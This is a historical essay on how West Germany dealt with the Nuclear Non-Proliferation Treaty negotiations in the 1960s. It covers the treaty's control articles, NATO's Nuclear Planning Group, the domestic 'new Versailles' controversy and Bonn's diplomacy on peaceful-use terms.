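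In March 1966 Washington tried to narrow the gap by defining "control" as the ability to fire nuclear weapons "without the concurrent decision of an existing nuclear-weapon state". Ball had insisted on this wording over Foster's objection that it suggested two parties deciding together. The British wondered whether "fire" covered dropping a bomb from an aircraft. Bonn asked whether NATO's supreme commander could still release warheads to German units in a war, and the Americans replied that the president's decision to release them would count as the concurrent decision.

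Semyon Tsarapkin, the Soviet negotiator, rejected the American definition because it would let allies own nuclear weapons and have them at their disposal, and would forbid only the right to fire them. His description was fair, since the wording still made room for the MLF. But Oleg Grinevsky, a member of his delegation, told the Americans privately that Moscow would not insist in the end that the treaty ban existing NATO arrangements, though Soviet speakers would denounce them. Tsarapkin took a harder line a few days later, so the Americans could not be sure which man to believe.

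The final bargain was close to Grinevsky's version. Both sides softened their positions in talks in Geneva in August 1966, and by the autumn Washington was ready to give up jointly owned weapons. On 18 October Rusk decided to give the new language to the Soviets before showing it to the Germans and the other allies, since he saw no use in stirring them up until he knew that Moscow was serious. The American ambassador to NATO told the allies only the principle that the United States would not transfer nuclear weapons or relinquish control over them. Erhard's coalition broke up on 27 October, and the Americans gave the text of Article I to Brandt, the new foreign minister, on 20 December.

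The final text of Article I bans transfer "to any recipient whatsoever", and Article II bans non-nuclear states from receiving such transfers. The negotiators had dropped the word "national", so alliances and jointly owned fleets count as recipients, not only states. They had also dropped the American definition of control and the Soviet clauses on emplacement, use and allied personnel. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts containing these articles in August 1967.

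### What Washington said the text left alone

Since the articles did not mention NATO, Bonn wanted to know how to read them. Rusk began to answer when Knappstein called on him on 29 December 1966. According to the American record, the U.S. Department of State's *German Concern Over Draft NPT Text* (1966), Rusk promised, besides the assurances on nuclear sharing, consultation and a federated Europe, that the treaty would not bar delivery systems and that "some type of ANF" could still be worked out. He must have meant a force whose owners assigned their weapons to NATO without giving them away.

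In January 1967 Foster told the German ambassador that the treaty permitted whatever it did not prohibit. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), a collection of declassified documents on the treaty, says that American officials did not want to flaunt weapons arrangements aimed at the Soviet bloc. The same month, American officials gave Bonn a summary of their interpretations, and they went over the text with German diplomats through the winter. In July 1968 the administration sent the Senate the final interpretations, written as answers to questions from allies.

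| Arrangement | American reading of Articles I and II |
|---|---|
| American warheads on German soil in American custody | Permitted, since nobody transfers weapons or control |
| German aircraft and missiles that can carry them | Permitted, since the articles cover bombs and warheads and not delivery systems |
| Release of warheads to German units in a war | The treaty would no longer govern after a decision to go to war |
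| Consultation and planning within NATO | Permitted, if no weapons or control change hands |
| A jointly owned fleet such as the MLF | Forbidden, since the fleet's owners would be a recipient |
| A federated European state that includes Britain or France | Permitted to succeed to their nuclear status, if it controls its own external security |

The American answer on wartime release differed from the one Bonn had received in 1966. The Americans had then argued that releasing warheads on the president's decision would not transfer them into national control. Once that definition was gone, they argued instead that the treaty would have ceased to apply by the time of a wartime release. This made little practical difference to a German pilot, but it was a bolder legal claim because the treaty makes no exception for war.

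Whether Articles I and II allowed a European nuclear force depended on the difference between transfer and succession. A European defence community of separate states would be a recipient, so Britain could not transfer nuclear weapons to it. A true federation would succeed Britain or France as a state and inherit its nuclear status. For any arrangement short of federation, Rusk had told Knappstein, Europeans could rely on the treaty's five-yearly reviews and the right to withdraw.

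Other allies relied on the same interpretations. In April 1968 Australian officials told visiting American experts that they would not consider signing unless the treaty was interpreted to let an ally station nuclear weapons on Australian soil. That month Nicholas Katzenbach, Ball's successor as under secretary of state, asked the defence secretary, Clark Clifford, to reassure NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, the new forum for allied consultation, that the treaty would not interfere with its work.

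The Americans also showed their interpretations to Soviet diplomats before the Senate received them. Moscow neither endorsed them nor publicly contested them at the time. Schnippenkötter, the West German disarmament commissioner, called the result a conscious dissent between the superpowers, since both had signed the same text knowing that they read it differently. Knappstein had asked Rusk for a treaty that would commit the Russians to an agreed interpretation, and Rusk had agreed that there was no point in a treaty that merely concealed differences.

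The ambiguity probably suited both superpowers, since a public fight over NATO's warheads would have delayed a treaty that both wanted. In January 1968 American officials believed that Moscow, which had at first wanted extra controls on West Germany, now took a wider view of proliferation after the Chinese nuclear tests and the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. Bonn, whose territory held many of the warheads, had only an American interpretation on which Moscow stayed silent, and opponents of signature could attack this at home.

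### What Bonn lost

Articles I and II left in place everything West Germany had in 1966. Its forces kept their aircraft and missiles, the warheads stayed in American custody, and Bonn had no weapons programme of its own to give up.

The MLF, which Bonn had wanted and had offered to pay for, would very likely have failed even without a non-proliferation treaty. The wish for a treaty did weaken support for the MLF in London, and it gave Foster and others in Washington a reason to argue against it. But Johnson stepped back in December 1964 because the allies were divided, at a time when Gromyko was refusing to discuss a treaty on American terms. Congress would have had to change the law, the British would not join on terms that Bonn liked, and Johnson was not going to build the MLF with the Germans alone. Article I made the failure permanent and ended Bonn's hope that a later president might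 try again.

The treaty also narrowed the European option. Under the American draft of 1965, Britain could have put its whole arsenal into a European force that decided by majority vote. The final text requires a federation with its own foreign and defence policy, which no government in the 1960s expected soon. The right Bonn lost had depended on Britain or France being willing to give up its weapons, and neither was.

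The greater loss for Bonn was in bargaining power. In July 1965 Schröder had said publicly that Germany would renounce nuclear weapons towards its allies in return for a multilateral force "or something similar", and that a reunified Germany could join a worldwide treaty. By the end of 1966 Washington was no longer offering such a force, and the Soviet Union had offered nothing towards reunification. Bonn could now bargain only over the strength of the American assurances. Some German leaders wanted the United States to guarantee that it would permanently uphold its interpretation of the European option, because a later administration could otherwise withdraw that interpretation.

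## What did NATO's Nuclear Planning Group give Bonn?

While the Multilateral Force was failing, Washington began instead to offer its allies information about nuclear weapons and a part in planning their use. Officials called this consultation "software" and shared ownership of the weapons "hardware". With software, Bonn would learn what weapons NATO had and could argue about the plans, but the Americans would keep the warheads and the decision to use them.

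In the 1950s American officials told the allies little about the nuclear weapons in NATO's own war plans. In June 1960, two and a half years after NATO had agreed that allied forces would help deliver nuclear warheads, West German leaders disagreed about who could authorise their use. Adolf Heusinger, the highest-ranking West German general, maintained that NATO's supreme commander needed the unanimous approval of the alliance's council. Strauss, then defence minister, thought the American president's authority would be enough, but admitted that the question was deliberately vague. Sayle (2020), in *A Nuclear Education*, argues that American officials gradually came to see the allies' ignorance as a cause of NATO's quarrels, and that Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, decided to educate the allies.

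### From McNamara's proposal to a permanent body

On 31 May 1965 McNamara proposed that a "Select Committee" of four or five defence ministers study how allies could take a larger part in nuclear planning, including for American strategic forces, and consult in a crisis. According to *The Special Committee* (Hughes 1966), a review by the State Department's intelligence chief, Erhard told McNamara in June that he liked the idea, but his officials worried that the committee would replace the MLF. The Americans replied that it would supplement it. France saw "no usefulness" in the proposal and stayed out.

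So many other allies wanted to join that the committee grew to ten and became the "Special Committee". Washington thought ten was too many to discuss secrets frankly, so the committee divided into three working groups, on information, communications and nuclear planning. The planning group did the important work. Washington wanted only four members in it: the United States, Britain, West Germany and Italy. The Dutch minister had instructions to insist on including a smaller country, and his government wanted that to be the Netherlands. When the ministers met in November, they drew lots for a fifth seat, which went to Turkey.

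The Special Committee could only make recommendations to NATO's council. In December 1966 the allies replaced it with two permanent bodies. The Nuclear Defence Affairs Committee was open to any interested member. The detailed discussions took place in the smaller Nuclear Planning Group (NPG), where the United States, Britain, West Germany and Italy had permanent seats and other allies took turns. The NPG first met in Washington in April 1967. Like the Special Committee, it could not bind governments.

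The permanent seat on the NPG raised Bonn's rank in the alliance. NATO had just abolished its Standing Group, in which the United States, Britain and France had directed military planning without West Germany. Hughes expected the NPG to be the only formal "inner circle" left.

### What the ministers learned and wrote

At each meeting, American and British officials disclosed more than before, and von Hassel, the West German defence minister, pressed less hard for hardware.

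| Meeting | What the ministers heard | Von Hassel's position on hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 27 November 1965 | The stockpiles in Europe by type, country and nationality of the delivery forces; numbers and yields of American strategic weapons | The committee could not replace a collective nuclear force |
| 17–18 February 1966 | How the United States assesses the threat, and how it buys, deploys and targets strategic weapons | Consultation alone would not satisfy Germany, but he did not press for a collective force |
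| 28–29 April 1966 | Tactical weapons available to NATO; lessons of British war games held in Germany | He left out his usual reservation |
| 26 July 1966 | Proposals for a permanent body | He let the ministers drop hardware from its mandate, if the record showed that they had not excluded the subject |

In February the ministers of the non-nuclear countries asked for assurances that were hard to reconcile. They wanted a prompt nuclear response to any attack on them, but they did not want anyone to use nuclear weapons too early, least of all from their own territory. They also wanted all members to share the risk of devastation as equally as possible. McNamara said he had learned more about his colleagues' views in three hours than in the previous five years.

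These questions mattered more to West Germany than to most allies. Kieninger, in *Promoting Integration and Avoiding Isolation*, calls it the only member certain to be destroyed by its own allies' nuclear weapons in an all-out war. From the April briefings, the ministers concluded that fallout and the danger of escalation made it hard to predict whether NATO would gain by using tactical weapons first in anything short of general war.

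The NPG then had to work out when NATO might use nuclear weapons. In November 1969 it agreed on provisional guidelines for the first use of tactical nuclear weapons in NATO's defence, which Britain and West Germany had drafted together. The guidelines envisaged a limited use that would persuade an attacker to stop. The group also agreed on guidelines for consulting allies before any use, and NATO's defence ministers adopted both texts in December. The guidelines gave Bonn a say in the doctrine but no vote on any particular launch. They also came too late to explain why Brandt's government had decided to sign the NPT, which it signed between the two meetings. Kamp (2025), in *Basics of a New Nuclear Strategy*, still recommends the Cold War rules on use, consultation and targeting as a starting point for NATO.

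### The weapons that stayed in Germany

Many American nuclear weapons were already deployed in West Germany. On 4 June 1965, four days after McNamara made his proposal, Erhard mentioned that McNamara had briefed him on them and said he wished he could publish the numbers. The *Memorandum of Conversation with West German chancellor Ludwig Erhard, 'Nuclear Matters'* (1965) records that George McGhee, the US ambassador in Bonn, replied that people often overlooked that Germany "was actually the third largest nuclear country in the world". This was a fair description of the weapons' location, but West Germany did not control them.

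Accounts differ on how much say Bonn had over the use of NATO's tactical nuclear weapons. Hughes wrote in 1966 that West Germany already helped decide when and where NATO would use them, because of the two-key system. Lutsch denies that the system gave Bonn any such say, citing a West German diplomatic telegram of May 1960, according to which Bonn had neither the right nor the means to hold German units back if NATO's supreme commander ordered them to fire.

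Lutsch's account is more convincing, because otherwise Johnson would have conceded nothing in his letter to Kiesinger of 9 September 1968. Johnson promised not to order a "selective release" of nuclear weapons to German forces if the chancellor objected. This gave Bonn a real veto, but only over limited use by its own troops. Bonn still could not formally forbid the Americans to fire their own weapons from German territory or at targets on it. The promise came directly from the president and remained in force under later governments in both countries.

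Bonn also had to defend its forces' existing nuclear role. Throughout the 1960s the Pentagon wanted to move West Germany's F-104G Starfighters from nuclear to conventional missions, because the aircraft were vulnerable, and to assign the German Pershing missiles to nuclear roles. McNamara pressed hardest in July 1966, the same month he was urging Bonn to accept a permanent planning body. German officials suspected that he wanted to take nuclear weapons away from some of their forces, perhaps so that a nuclear war could be confined to Europe.

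They resisted, and the two governments agreed that the Starfighters would keep mainly nuclear missions for the time being. In October 1970 the NPG adopted an American–German study on the role of nuclear strike forces in Europe. NATO used it to develop guidelines confirming that non-nuclear allies would contribute to the supreme commander's strike plan. The new defence minister, Helmut Schmidt, told Brandt that the study also allowed the fullest use of strike aircraft in a conventional war. Bonn was therefore using its part in nuclear planning to protect the nuclear delivery systems it already had.

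### Did consultation replace a share in ownership?

In his September 1966 review, Hughes found that Bonn had pressed less and less urgently for a hardware solution since the spring of 1965. One reason was that the Special Committee gave the Germans a place to voice their concerns. The MLF talks had also stopped, and France had caused a crisis in NATO by leaving its integrated command. War seemed less likely than it had in the early 1960s, and many Germans hoped for better relations with Eastern Europe, which a new demand for nuclear weapons would endanger. Most allies would have been unenthusiastic about such a demand, and France openly hostile.

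The order of events suggests that consultation did not persuade Bonn to give up hardware. The decline that Hughes described began at least six months before the Special Committee first met, and Johnson had already stepped back from the MLF in December 1964. Most of Hughes's reasons explain why asking had become useless or damaging, so the Germans may still have wanted a share. Erhard was still asking Johnson to keep the option open in July 1966. But the committee probably made it easier for von Hassel to stop asking, because he could point to a seat in the inner circle and to a record that ruled nothing out.

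Hughes had a reason to be optimistic. He was writing just before ministers met in Rome to discuss making the committee permanent, as Washington wanted, and he relied on what German officials told Americans. His forecast that a permanent body "may well suffice" proved mostly right about NATO over the next few years, but it was a poor guide to how Bonn would react to the treaty.

Hughes thought that Bonn had softened its resistance to a non-proliferation treaty and would join one that met its minimum wishes for security and status, which might still include "some semblance" of hardware. Yet German objections multiplied early in 1967, weeks after the allies created the NPG. This seems to support Lanoszka's view that Bonn hedged.

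Lutsch's explanation still fits the nuclear weapons part of the dispute better. Much of the new resistance concerned civil reactors and obligations to Moscow, which no planning group could settle. On NATO's weapons, Bonn mostly wanted to be sure it could keep what it had. In December 1972 the American embassy reported that West Germany was "fully satisfied" with its position. The embassy may have been too ready to believe this, but by then Bonn had stopped asking for a jointly owned force. The main exception was the European option, which Bonn continued to defend.

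### Could the treaty be used against the NPG?

In January 1967 West German diplomats feared that the draft treaty would forbid the new Nuclear Planning Group (NPG) as well as the two-key system. *Draft Articles of Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1967), the Wilson Center's record of a talk between Knappstein and Foster on 13 January, shows that Knappstein raised NPG consultations. By April the Americans had confirmed in writing that the treaty would not affect consultation among allies.

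Moscow had not publicly accepted this reading, so once West Germany joined the treaty, the Soviet Union could have accused it of a breach.

This was still a worry when West Germany's defence council, the cabinet committee on security, discussed the NPT in January 1968. US Embassy Bonn's *FRG Defense Council Meeting on NPT* (1968) reported that Kiesinger welcomed the progress on inspections but criticised the treaty's "inflexibility", which he thought endangered the country's security in the longer term. He was prepared to consider signing, and even to be among the first to sign, if Washington met a few requests, including safeguards against Soviet pressure. A seat in the NPG did not address this complaint, because he was worried about what Moscow might do with the treaty years later.

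A month later Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, tried to reassure Rainer Barzel, a leading CDU politician whom Kiesinger had sent to Washington. Rostow said the Soviets had at first wanted the treaty to end both McNamara's committee and the two-key system. He said the Americans had refused, and the Soviets now knew they could not raise either subject. His account was probably accurate, but the superpowers' understanding was private, and Barzel could not hold the Soviet Union to it.

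Some West German diplomats remained unconvinced. After the invasion of Czechoslovakia, Kiesinger asked the Foreign Office what would happen if West Germany did not sign. Wilhelm Grewe, the ambassador to NATO, argued in *Consequences of a potential German non-signing of the NP Treaty* (1968) that the treaty's failure would benefit the alliance and was probably even a condition of its future viability. NATO ambassadors prepared the ministers' nuclear discussions, so Grewe knew well what consultation had given his country.

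To remedy this, Bonn made American officials repeat their interpretation at every opportunity, which increasingly annoyed them. Lutsch defends the practice as a way of giving political weight to assurances that lay outside the treaty. He has a point, because each public repetition made it harder for a later administration to retreat or for Moscow to claim that it had never known how NATO read the text.

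## Why did West German leaders compare the treaty to Versailles?

In February 1967, while diplomats in Washington were still reviewing the American assurances, leading politicians in Bonn publicly attacked the draft treaty as a new Versailles. They had a real grievance, that Germany's former enemies were again deciding its rank without consulting it. The uproar also suited a government that wanted a better text. But the critics cared most about Germany's standing, which new wording could do little to change.

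### The phrases and their speakers

| Phrase | Speaker and setting | Allusion |
|---|---|---|
| "A new Versailles", of "cosmic" dimensions | Strauss, in the press by 12 February 1967 | The peace treaty of 1919, which the victors of the First World War drafted without Germany. It took territory, demanded reparations and limited the army. Germans called it a *Diktat*, a dictated peace |
| "A Morgenthau Plan squared" | Adenauer, aged 91 and out of office, in the press by 12 February 1967 | A 1944 proposal by Henry Morgenthau, the US treasury secretary, to strip Germany of heavy industry and make it a farming country |
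| "Super-Yalta" | Strauss, according to American officials on 1 March 1967 | The conference of February 1945 at which Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin settled much of Europe's post-war order |
| "The diktat of the atomic giants" | Headline in the tabloid *Bild*, between 10 and 21 February 1967 | Versailles |
| "Atomic complicity" | Kiesinger, to journalists, 27 February 1967 | None. He was accusing Washington and Moscow of acting as accomplices |

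Schrafstetter's *The Long Shadow of the Past*, a study of how memory shaped the German nuclear debate, traces the first two phrases to the newspaper Welt am Sonntag. Neither she nor Kuentzel records the occasion on which Strauss and Adenauer used them. Adenauer also said, while visiting the Spanish dictator Francisco Franco, that he hoped the Federal Republic would not sign its own death warrant. Fritz Berg, the president of the industrial federation, echoed the Morgenthau theme, claiming that one could calculate when an unamended treaty would reduce West Germany to an agrarian state.

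"Super-Yalta" is harder to trace. *Reasons for West German Opposition to the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Hughes, 1967) credits it to Strauss, and its summary reads as if he had used it when he wrote to Kiesinger in mid-February. But neither "Yalta" nor "Versailles" appears in Strauss's *Letter, Minister Franz J. Strauß to Chancellor Kurt G. Kiesinger* (1967), where the closest phrase is "super-cartel of the world powers". Schrafstetter adds that the comparison with Yalta began in France, which had its own reason to resent the conference because it had not been invited. Neither historian attributes "superpower diktat" to any politician, so the *Bild* headline is the nearest match.

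Kiesinger's charge caused the most trouble abroad because he was head of government. On 27 February he told journalists that NATO was being hollowed out and complained of "atomic complicity" between Washington and Moscow. He later said he had done so quite deliberately. According to the New York Times, the remark enraged President Johnson, who stayed angry about it.

### What wording could and could not answer

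Hughes surveyed the complaints during the uproar. Much of the public argument was about industry and science, but he thought the deepest antagonism was psychological, political and military.

Industrial concerns were the easiest to settle in writing. Critics feared that the treaty would cut West Germany off from "spin-off", the civilian technology that nuclear powers gained from weapons work, and that communist inspectors would spy on its plants. German experts disagreed about whether lacking spin-off would do harm. Karl Wirtz, a reactor specialist, told the cabinet's defence council that it would not damage peaceful research, but Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, one of the country's most respected physicists, told CDU deputies that the draft treaty would harm both industry and science. Promises about peaceful use and careful inspection rules could meet these concerns, and Washington quickly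 offered some.

The nuclear industry itself was fairly calm. The German Atomic Forum, the industry's association, published a critical statement only after the research minister, Gerhard Stoltenberg, had urgently asked for one, and a leading trade journal deplored the "hysteria". Politicians talked so much about reactors and technical progress partly because the Federal Republic had already renounced nuclear weapons, according to the editors' note to Huemer's *Zur Strategie der Kriegsverhinderung* (1967), an Austrian essay on the treaty that a West German journal published that March. A politician who complained about losing the military option would have invited the question of why he wanted it.

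Wording could only partly answer the complaint that the treaty ruled out a European nuclear force. Under the American interpretation, a full European federation could inherit British or French weapons. Kurt Birrenbach, who chaired a CDU/CSU committee on the treaty, thought such a federation highly unlikely. He imagined a looser "central entity" that might in time take control of the French force and possibly the British one. He also asked why West Europeans could not at least run a joint nuclear-armed missile defence force. Schröder, now defence minister, had raised these weapons in cabinet on 11 January. A sentence exempting them would have been easy to write, but the superpowers refused to reopen Articles I and II. Brandt did not think the point important. He told journalists on 27 January that a united Europe would not be bound by promises made before it existed.

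The fear that Moscow would use the treaty to gain influence inside NATO depended on how one undefined word was interpreted. On 2 July 1968, the day after the treaty opened for signature, Strauss asked Brandt to comment on a note that he said came from "French friends", which is attached to his *Letter, Minister Franz J. Strauß to Federal Minister of Foreign Affairs* (1968). Its unnamed author pointed out that the articles banned "indirect" control over nuclear weapons. The Americans took this to mean steps that would let a state possess weapons of its own. The Soviets, he argued, took it to mean anything that might indirectly lead to possession. They could therefore object to an alliance with a nuclear power, push Germany towards neutrality, and stop civilian research whenever its results might help make a bomb. He advised governments to get the Soviet interpretation in writing before they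 signed.

Brandt answered three weeks later by forwarding comments from Schnippenkötter, which are reproduced with Brandt's *Letter, Minister Willy Brandt to Franz J. Strauß* (1968). Schnippenkötter corrected the note on one important point: Moscow did not object to every alliance, since it treated NATO in its existing form as compatible with the treaty. Otherwise he conceded a great deal:

- The Soviet reading of "control" was legally as legitimate as the American one. Washington's decision to drop the Multilateral Force even favoured it.
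- Moscow would apply the ban generously to states whose intentions it considered peaceful and strictly to any state it accused of renewed aggression.
- No court could settle the disagreement, so governments would always have to argue about it politically.

Bonn had tried to close this gap in 1967 by asking Washington to put its earlier definition of control into the written interpretations. The Americans refused, because a new discussion would have let Moscow question NATO arrangements that it was quietly tolerating. They told the Germans that on this issue ambiguity was "a virtue". Instead, at a secret meeting of the NATO Council on 20 April 1967, they defined control orally as "the independent power to use nuclear weapons". A definition in the treaty would have answered the objection, but the superpowers could agree only by leaving it out.

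Moscow also claimed a right to intervene in West Germany under Articles 53 and 107 of the UN Charter, which allowed measures against the enemy states of the Second World War. *Staatssekretär Duckwitz an die Botschaft in Washington* (1969), a January telegram to the embassy in Washington, quotes a television interview in which Kiesinger put this claim first among his objections. He said the Soviets wanted to treat the Germans as a "pariah" while demanding their signature.

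No redrafting could remove West Germany's permanent inequality with Britain and France, because the whole treaty rested on it. Grewe told his American colleague at NATO that the treaty would "institutionalize inequality". He said West Germany had accepted the existing inequalities in the hope that they were temporary. Hughes thought Grewe was far more extreme than most West Germans, but he believed that most of them rejected a permanently lower rank than Britain and France. Kiesinger told journalists off the record on 24 February that it was "particularly difficult" to make a decision affecting his country's rank in the world. A time limit would have made the inequality look temporary. American officials heard in April that Kiesinger thought he needed one, perhaps of 15 years, to make the treaty acceptable to his party.

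New wording also could not change how the superpowers had reached their bargain. Kuentzel writes that Washington kept the autumn 1966 talks secret and gave German diplomats contradictory or misleading answers while they were under way. American officials tried to make up for this by consulting "patiently and exhaustively", as they wrote in an April 1967 briefing for Johnson held by the National Security Archive. They also noted that most later changes to the draft responded directly to German requests. But when Kiesinger met Johnson on 26 April, he complained about the "quality" of the consultations. The New York Times reported that Johnson lost his temper and shouted that he had the best foreign minister in the world.

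The last objection was that Bonn would be giving something up without any progress on reunification, which no wording in the treaty could have brought about. Politicians seldom stated this objection openly. The Times of London suggested on 21 February that this was because some Germans hoped to trade the nuclear option for reunification, and Bonn would be completely isolated if it said so. Schrafstetter describes a wider fear that renouncing nuclear weapons would lead the Western allies to recognise East Germany and Poland's western border.

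Brandt's visit to Washington in February 1967 supports Hughes's judgment about what mattered most. Brandt returned with promises on civilian nuclear energy and an American commitment to tell Moscow about the interpretations given to allies, but the attacks in Bonn intensified.

### Strauss, the fundamentalists and the pragmatists

Strauss wrote to Kiesinger on 15 February in reaction to press reports of that visit. He suspected that Brandt had hinted that West Germany would sign. He had also heard that the United States was threatening to withhold enriched nuclear fuel, and he told the chancellor that Bonn must not sign out of fear of world opinion or under "American blackmail". He argued that the treaty would end Europe's prospects of political union and destroy what was left of the alliance's spirit. He said he would not consent to a cabinet decision based on the argument that Bonn had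 no choice, and that he would fight the treaty first inside the government and the party, and then in public. Within days a newspaper reported that he was threatening to break up the coalition.

Hughes's figure of 70 opponents in parliament was an upper limit, in a joint CDU and CSU group of about 250. His summary gave "an estimated 70" CDU and CSU deputies who opposed the treaty because of the European force, but the body of his report said "perhaps as many as 70". The embassy's estimate for 21 February was that "no more than 70" would vote against the treaty for various reasons, even after some changes. But the embassy also found very few outright supporters in any party. Most Social Democrats thought opposition useless because West Germany would have to sign anyway.

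Hughes expected Bonn to sign eventually, but he saw how Strauss could make signing politically damaging. If CSU ministers resigned, undecided CDU members might refuse to support the treaty. Kiesinger would then have to pass it with Social Democratic and liberal votes and only a minority of his own party. Strauss also reportedly urged Kiesinger to have de Gaulle publicly oppose a German signature, which would have shifted blame away from Bonn, but Kiesinger refused.

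In late summer 1968 Strauss went further and told CSU colleagues that he would end the party's joint parliamentary group with the CDU if the government prepared to sign the treaty. He regretted letting Brandt and the Foreign Office begin detailed negotiations, which he thought had obscured the treaty's basic faults.

According to the Wilson Center, the diplomats whom critics called "fundamentalists" also wanted to stop West Germany from signing, but they preferred the detailed discussion that Strauss regretted. Schnippenkötter and Grewe were the best informed of them. By calling for a "good NPT", which they knew was out of reach, they could oppose the treaty while appearing to improve it. They also contradicted their own minister in public. Helmut Schmidt, who led the Social Democrats in the Bundestag, said that as foreign minister he would have dismissed Grewe.

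Their critics, who called themselves "pragmatists and realists", also disliked much of the treaty but thought West Germany would have to join it. Politicians made similar arguments. Herbert Wehner, the Social Democrats' deputy leader, argued that the country could lose its reputation as a troublemaker only by making concessions in advance. Ernst Majonica, a CDU foreign-policy specialist, said that being the only state to refuse would do it too much harm. Even Grewe admitted that standing alone would suggest that Bonn wanted its own bomb.

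Strauss seems to have understood that the fundamentalists' method had a weakness, since each improvement Bonn won by negotiating made it harder to keep refusing the treaty. Schnippenkötter's comments of July 1968 illustrate this difficulty. He listed the treaty's dangers, then wrote that Bonn agreed with it "in principle" and should protect itself with reservations tied to its signature. Brandt had given Strauss an official paper that both sides could use, and in February 1969 the CSU's weekly, which Strauss edited, printed it in full.

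### Conviction and bargaining

Several members of the government later admitted that the uproar had been useful. On the day he spoke of complicity, Kiesinger said that the campaign had been too loud but had helped Bonn's negotiating position. Stoltenberg told the Bundestag in April that such a wide and sharp debate had been useful. Günter Diehl, who ran the government's press office under Kiesinger, told Kuentzel in 1990 that the chancellor had welcomed some resistance for tactical reasons. Kiesinger could then tell the nuclear powers that the treaty would find no broad majority at home without concessions. Diehl said that "the controversy had to be credible" for this to work.

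Diehl was speaking more than twenty years later, and his account makes a government that had nearly lost control look clever. Kiesinger used the uproar but had not arranged it. On 16 February he and Barzel had to step in at a meeting of their own deputies to contain the criticism, and he also wrote to Adenauer asking for restraint.

Strauss probably meant what he said. He used the same tone in a letter marked "Personal" as in public, and he was still threatening to split his parliamentary group after the treaty's text had improved. Comparisons like his also predated the treaty. When the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to ban all but underground nuclear tests, German politicians and journalists complained of another Versailles and another Yalta. Strauss compared that agreement to Munich, the 1938 settlement in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia.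 The test ban's text was final by then, so nobody could have hoped to improve it, though the protests brought American and British declarations that it implied no recognition of East Germany.

The campaign strengthened Bonn's position in Washington but weakened it nearly everywhere else. The United States had the Geneva disarmament talks adjourned for more consultation among the allies. But other non-nuclear states began to distance themselves from Bonn when they presented their own objections. *Status of the nonproliferation treaty negotiations* (1967), an American intelligence paper dated 28 February, lists reservations in Italy, Japan and India as well as in Germany. Bonn's complaints about discrimination and civilian research were widely shared, but its talk of Versailles was not, and Schrafstetter thinks that talk damaged a legitimate case.

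### The Nazi past on both sides of the argument

The comparison to Versailles reminded Western governments of Hitler's rise to power, which many people believed the harsh treatment of Germany after 1919 had helped cause. Strauss said in August 1965 that nuclear discrimination could produce "a new kind of Führer" who would promise and acquire the bomb. Allied officials took the idea seriously. In March 1963 the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to Kennedy that West Germany should renounce nuclear weapons voluntarily and alongside many other states, so that no future nationalist could denounce the restrictions as "another Versailles". By the end of that year, members of the West German government were using that phrase about the test ban.

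The same history gave other countries a reason to insist on a German signature. Macmillan told Kennedy that no British or American government could calmly accept a Germany with nuclear weapons. The New York Times wrote in July 1968 that if any government on earth could not abstain from the treaty, it was West Germany's. Some German journalists agreed. Sebastian Haffner compared the February campaign to those run by Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister. Reinhard Appel, writing in a Social Democratic paper, accepted that Germany's past made it a special case, but saw this as a reason for Bonn to criticise the treaty constructively.

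The rise of the far-right National Democratic Party (NPD) made the dilemma harder. The party won over 7 per cent of the vote in two state elections in 1966 and 9.8 per cent in a third in 1968. Kiesinger brought up its gains in talks about the treaty with Johnson's envoy John McCloy and with Harold Wilson, the British prime minister. Wilson replied that the party reminded him of the Welsh Nationalists, and that he still wanted Bonn to sign. In September 1968, officials in Bonn warned that NPD successes combined with a refusal to sign could leave West Germany completely isolated.

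Schrafstetter admits that there were few explicit links between nuclear policy and the politics of the past. Her evidence explains the language on both sides better than any particular decision, because Soviet pressure and the wish for equality with Britain and France would have pushed Bonn in the same directions. It does show why the CDU and CSU found the timing so difficult. Signing would ease suspicion abroad, but by April 1969 they feared that if they signed before the autumn election, they would lose "a significant number of votes" to the NPD.

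## Which peaceful-use and exit terms did Bonn and Rome win in the text?

While politicians in Bonn argued over comparisons with Versailles, West German diplomats worked on the parts of the draft that were still negotiable. Washington and Moscow would not reopen Articles I and II, but they were more flexible on civilian nuclear energy, the treaty's duration and the right to withdraw. Other governments changed a good deal of the text on these subjects between early 1967 and June 1968. Bonn played a large part in those changes, though a smaller one than its critics later claimed.

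### Negotiating without a seat

The superpowers presented their drafts to the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, to which West Germany did not belong. The internal history released by the U.S. Department of State lists the members as five NATO states, five Warsaw Pact states and eight nonaligned ones, including Brazil, India, Mexico, Nigeria and Sweden. France refused to take part, so Italy was the only Euratom country represented. West Germany also had no vote in the UN General Assembly, which debated the text in the spring of 1968.

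Bonn therefore worked mainly through Washington. From January 1967 Berndt von Staden, a counsellor at the West German embassy, took questions to the American arms control agency almost every day and telegraphed the answers home. He had no authority to negotiate. Adrian Fisher, the agency's deputy director, once asked him for a few days' rest because the agency's staff could not keep up.

In April Schnippenkötter arrived in Washington with a four-page list of about fifty points. Some hundred scientists, lawyers, economists and officers had worked on it. Kuentzel, who interviewed several participants, reports that one round of talks lasted nine days. The Americans had stored earlier German statements on a computer and quoted them back whenever the delegation changed its position.

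The Foreign Office told the cabinet that the talks had produced clauses in the treaty text to protect peaceful use, the prospect of disarmament clauses and "certain improvements" in the procedural ones. The American briefing paper of 21 April 1967 for Johnson's visit, available in the Wilson Center's digital archive, gives the same impression. It sets out West German suggestions that Washington had already written into its draft. There was reason to stress success in both papers, since the Foreign Office had to persuade a sceptical cabinet and the American paper was meant to prepare Johnson to meet Kiesinger. The draft was also only an American one, and Moscow rejected its article on inspections within a week.

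Bonn also sought Italy's help. Italy had supported the treaty until the end of 1966. In January 1967 Grewe began to plan joint tactics with Italian diplomats, and the two delegations then resisted together in NATO's council. Italy had its own objections to a discriminatory treaty, but it also considered a German signature indispensable and wanted terms that Bonn could accept. The partnership had limits, because Italian ministers did not want voters to associate them with German complaints, and more than sixty Italian physicists published a letter supporting the treaty in March 1967.

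Bonn also exchanged views with Japan, India and Brazil. American officials accused it of acting as a "gang leader", but the countries' interests overlapped too little for them to form a bloc. One participant told Kuentzel that German diplomats simply encouraged anyone who said something useful to say it more clearly next time.

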